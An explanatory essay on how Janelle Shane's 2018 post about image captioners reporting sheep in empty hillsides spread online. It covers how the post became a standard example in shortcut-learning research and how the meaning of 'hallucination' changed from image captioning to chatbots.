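Microsoft plans to shut down the Image Analysis service, including its Florence model, on 25 September 2028. It suggests that customers who need image descriptions move to GPT models or to another product, Content Understanding. *Azure Retires 20+ Services and APIs This September* (Bissett, 2026) lists five older versions of the service, from 1.0 to 3.1, as due to retire on 13 September 2026. One of the earliest versions presumably captioned Shane's hillside pictures, in which case nobody can now repeat her test on the same version.

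## How the post spread and became a standard example of shortcuts and hallucination

On 3 March 2018, the day after Shane published her post, the MetaFilter user Lexica linked to it there. Anyone could still repeat Shane's test on Azure, and two hours later another MetaFilter reader had run the painting of Jesus with a lamb through the service. The MetaFilter discussion drew 38 comments. The technology news site Slashdot covered the post on 5 March and drew 201 comments, and the science magazine Nautilus reprinted it in full, with permission, on 6 March.

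Comment counts are a poor guide to how many people read a post. In much of the Slashdot thread, commenters used the sheep example as a pretext to argue over whether neural networks deserve to be called intelligent.

Lexica quoted only the post's examples of animals in odd places, while Slashdot's summary also included some of the empty hillsides. Nautilus kept the text but replaced Shane's title, a play on Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, with "This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep". Shane had used the verb "hallucinate" once in the post.

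Judging by the threads, the post may have spread so well because anyone could see the error and people could join in. One MetaFilter commenter, vogon_poet, remarked that these mistakes made far more sense than the usual ones, such as a network that misreads a picture after someone changes a single pixel. People had supplied the photographs for Shane's Twitter thread, and they could try Azure for free. They joked for some time about how it had labelled Jesus as male and 59 years old. Another reader captioned MetaFilter itself, whose pages are blue, as "Sheep on a lush blue Metafilter", with confidence 0.95.

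Commenters on both sites also recalled a story about a military neural network that had supposedly learned to spot tanks but had really learned the weather, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones (or the reverse, in some versions). The story has the same lesson as Shane's post, but her post included the pictures. A MetaFilter reader linked to a collection of sources that concludes the tank story is an urban legend.

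Shane told the sheep story again in her 2019 book, and publicity for the book spread it further. Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder*, a 20-minute radio interview from 8 November 2019, covers pick-up lines, self-driving cars and laundry. Only the programme's written introduction mentions the sheep.

### Stars, moons and the definition of a shortcut

The post's best-known academic use is in the shortcut-learning paper by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, which came out as a preprint in April 2020 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that November. They argue that many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks happen because the network has learned a rule that works on the usual tests but fails elsewhere.

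They illustrate this with a small experiment in which a simple three-layer network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to different places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes. In *Shortcuts*, a plainer account in The Gradient, three of the researchers point out that position and shape both fitted the training pictures, so there was no reason to expect the network to learn shape.

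Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network might learn by how well they generalise. The table applies their classes to the stars and moons. The memorising example was added here as an illustration.

| Class of rule | Example | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Systematically different pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | "Star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
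| Overfitting | Memorising each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Position, or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended | Shape | Works | Works | Works |

Networks are usually tested on pictures from the same collection as their training pictures, but held back from training. A shortcut and the intended rule both do well on such a test, so telling them apart requires pictures that differ systematically from that collection.

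Which shortcut a network takes also depends on its design. In the preprint, Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, the usual kind for photographs, would have prevented it from learning the position rule. Such a network can still learn to rely on grass to identify sheep.

The sheep became more prominent between the two versions. In the text of the preprint's introduction, a network classifies cows well until they appear away from grass, which shows that it was using grass to predict "cow". Sheep appear in the text only later, in a passage about training data. In the text of the journal version's introduction, a network describes a grass landscape as a "herd of grazing sheep", which shows that it was using grass to predict "sheep". The first figure in both versions shows a green hillside described as grazing sheep, an image that the journal credits to Shane's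 blog. The figure explains the error as a shortcut in which the network uses the background to recognise the main object. Shane had offered this explanation as a guess in her book, but the figure states it without qualification.

### Do the sheep fit the definition?

The paper's definition requires two measurements to call the sheep a shortcut, one showing good results on photographs like the training data and another showing poor results on photographs that differ from it. Shane took neither measurement, and her statement that the programs found sheep easily in fields and on mountainsides is an impression. The ratings of Microsoft's 2016 captioner come closer to meeting the definition, since they were much worse on Instagram pictures than on COCO ones, but that drop could have many causes besides a reliance on grass.

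An empty hillside also may not count as different data. Geirhos and colleagues call it "a typical grass landscape". In the invented example from earlier, nine in ten of the training hillsides have sheep and one in ten is empty. The training data therefore includes empty hillsides, and a program that always answers "sheep" gets them wrong in an ordinary test too. The rule might still be a shortcut, but one wrong caption would not show that. Showing it would require testing the program on a set of hillsides from somewhere with fewer sheep and finding a clearly lower score.

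The training data could plausibly have had almost no hillsides without animals if Microsoft collected its pictures by searching for objects, as it did for COCO. An empty hillside would then be out-of-distribution.

Geirhos and colleagues say a good test of this kind should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right answer, and be hard for most current models. Shane's sheep in odd places fit these conditions better than the hillside does. An orange sheep or a sheep in a car easily meets the first two, though two programs are too few to judge the third. Yet the paper uses only the hillside. For the opposite error, in which a network misses an animal because it is in the wrong place, it cites a cow on a beach from a 2018 paper by Beery, Van Horn and Perona. The indoor sheep in Shane's post, which were labeled as cats, would have been a closer counterpart to the hillside.

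The two errors together make a much stronger case for a shortcut than either does alone. A program that overused the word "sheep" would report sheep in empty fields, but it would not call a sheep in a living room a cat. Poor recognition of sheep would explain the mistake in the living room but not the sheep reported in empty fields. A rule that relies on the background predicts both errors. Since Shane's book attributes both to Azure, "shortcut" is probably the right word, even without error rates.

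The paper also adapts a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who warned against crediting animals with higher mental processes when lower ones would explain what they did. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls, but lost the ability when experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint. They recommend the same caution with networks, which should not be credited with recognising objects if a shortcut would explain their results. By this standard, a few photographs of hillsides where Azure reported absent sheep are enough to make it unsafe to assume that a program recognises sheep because it labels most pictures of them correctly, even if the photographs do not prove that Azure relied on grass.

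### What "hallucinate" meant

Shane did not define "hallucinated", and in 2018 the word had several meanings. In psychology, a hallucination is a perception-like experience without an outside stimulus. According to *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025), computer vision took the word from work on sharpening low-resolution images, where hallucinating was useful. In that work, a program hallucinates by filling in realistic detail that the original picture lacks.

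A week after Shane's post, Wired used "hallucination" in yet another sense. Tom Simonite's article of 9 March, "AI has a hallucination problem that's proving tough to fix", was about adversarial attacks, in which somebody subtly changes an image, text or recording so that a program misreads it. On 12 March a reader posted the article in the MetaFilter discussion of the sheep, labelled "Related". The connection is loose, because nobody had altered Shane's images to fool Azure. Language Log's *AI hallucinations* (2018), a post on a linguistics blog, observed that Google's translation program also went wrong without an attacker, producing fluent sentences from random strings of vowels.

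Wired later published an article that rejected the magazine's earlier usage. In the passage MIT News quotes, Louise Matsakis writes that algorithms fooled by altered inputs are not hallucinating but "seeing something that people don't". If the Slashdot commenters were right that Azure mistook pale stones for wool, it was responding to something in the field, so by Matsakis's standard it was not hallucinating.

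The definition that Rohrbach and colleagues gave captioning researchers that September avoids this difficulty. It covers any absent object, whatever prompted the caption to include it, and the sheep fit exactly. This meaning is still current. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sticks to objects in captions because they give the clearest right and wrong answers, while noting that other researchers now include wrong attributes, wrong relations between objects, or any inaccuracy at all. The sheep also fit the broader definition in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which covers any content that the image does not support. (That title echoes Dick's novel as well as Shane's post, so it is no evidence of her influence.)

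Researchers who work on text separately arrived at a similar idea. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces it from translations unrelated to the original sentence to summaries containing anything the source document does not support, even if it is true. It then became standard to distinguish statements that contradict the source from statements that cannot be confirmed from it. Reporting "sheep" on Shane's second hillside, where there were sheep nearby but none in the frame, could fit either category. The word contradicts the picture if it describes what is in the frame, but if it describes the place, it is true and cannot be confirmed from the picture.

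Most people now know the word "hallucination" from chatbots. Fortune (2024) describes the newer meaning as AI confidently presenting inaccurate information as true. *When Machines Imagine* (Banerjee, 2025) lists examples that include legal precedents ChatGPT made up and a false claim by Google's Bard about the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Azure's caption about grazing sheep was fluent and false in much the same way, although nobody can say that it was confident without its score. The main difference is that a lawyer checks a precedent against the world, while Shane checked a caption against a photograph. A captioner that reported sheep at the second hillside would be hallucinating because the photograph shows none, even though the same statement from a chatbot would be accurate.

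### What retellings changed

Retellings usually get the central fact right, that a program reported sheep in an empty field. They are less reliable about what Shane did and which program she used, and their mistakes tend to make the evidence look stronger than it was.

An early retelling on the personal blog danq.me correctly explains that people on the internet supplied the pictures of sheep in unusual places. It then attributes all the results to Azure, although Shane wrote on AI Weirdness that she mostly used NeuralTalk2 for them. It also describes a sheep in a tree, whereas Shane's example had goats. The blogger compares the errors to those of a toddler who has grown up in a suburb and calls the first cow he sees a dog. The comparison is a nice one, but it works best if a single program made all the mistakes.

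Other versions add a training experiment. The introduction to the Science Friday interview describes someone trying to train a network to recognise sheep and ending up with one that has learned to recognise green hills. This illustrates the problem fairly, but Shane trained nothing for the sheep post, and Azure was a general service for labelling photographs. In a review of her book on the blog Balloon Juice, the reviewer claims that Azure was very good at identifying sheep during training and then, "when it was put to the test", took any green pasture for a sheep. Shane's post contains no training results, so the reviewer in effect added the good score on familiar data that the definition of a shortcut requires, which nobody had measured. The reviewer also says that Azure overcounted giraffes, but Visual Chatbot made that error.

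*Sometimes too convenient*, Cyber Valley's press release for the shortcut paper, describes "the AI" as calling an empty green landscape a "herd of grazing animals" and also failing to recognise a cow on a beach. It doesn't mention sheep, Shane or Microsoft, and it attributes findings from two separate sources to one algorithm. This makes the case that the AI relies on backgrounds look stronger than it does in those sources. The release does call such examples anecdotes reported by other researchers.

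*Artificial Intelligence Takes Shortcuts Too* (2025), a lesson for children that cites Geirhos and colleagues, makes the same point with horses and camels. It describes a test of an image-description website with two pictures, each showing one horse and one camel. The site reported two camels when the animals stood in a desert and two horses when they stood in a fenced area with some greenery. Two pictures on an unnamed site are anecdotal evidence, as Shane's three hillsides were, but this test is better designed because the animals stay the same while the background changes.
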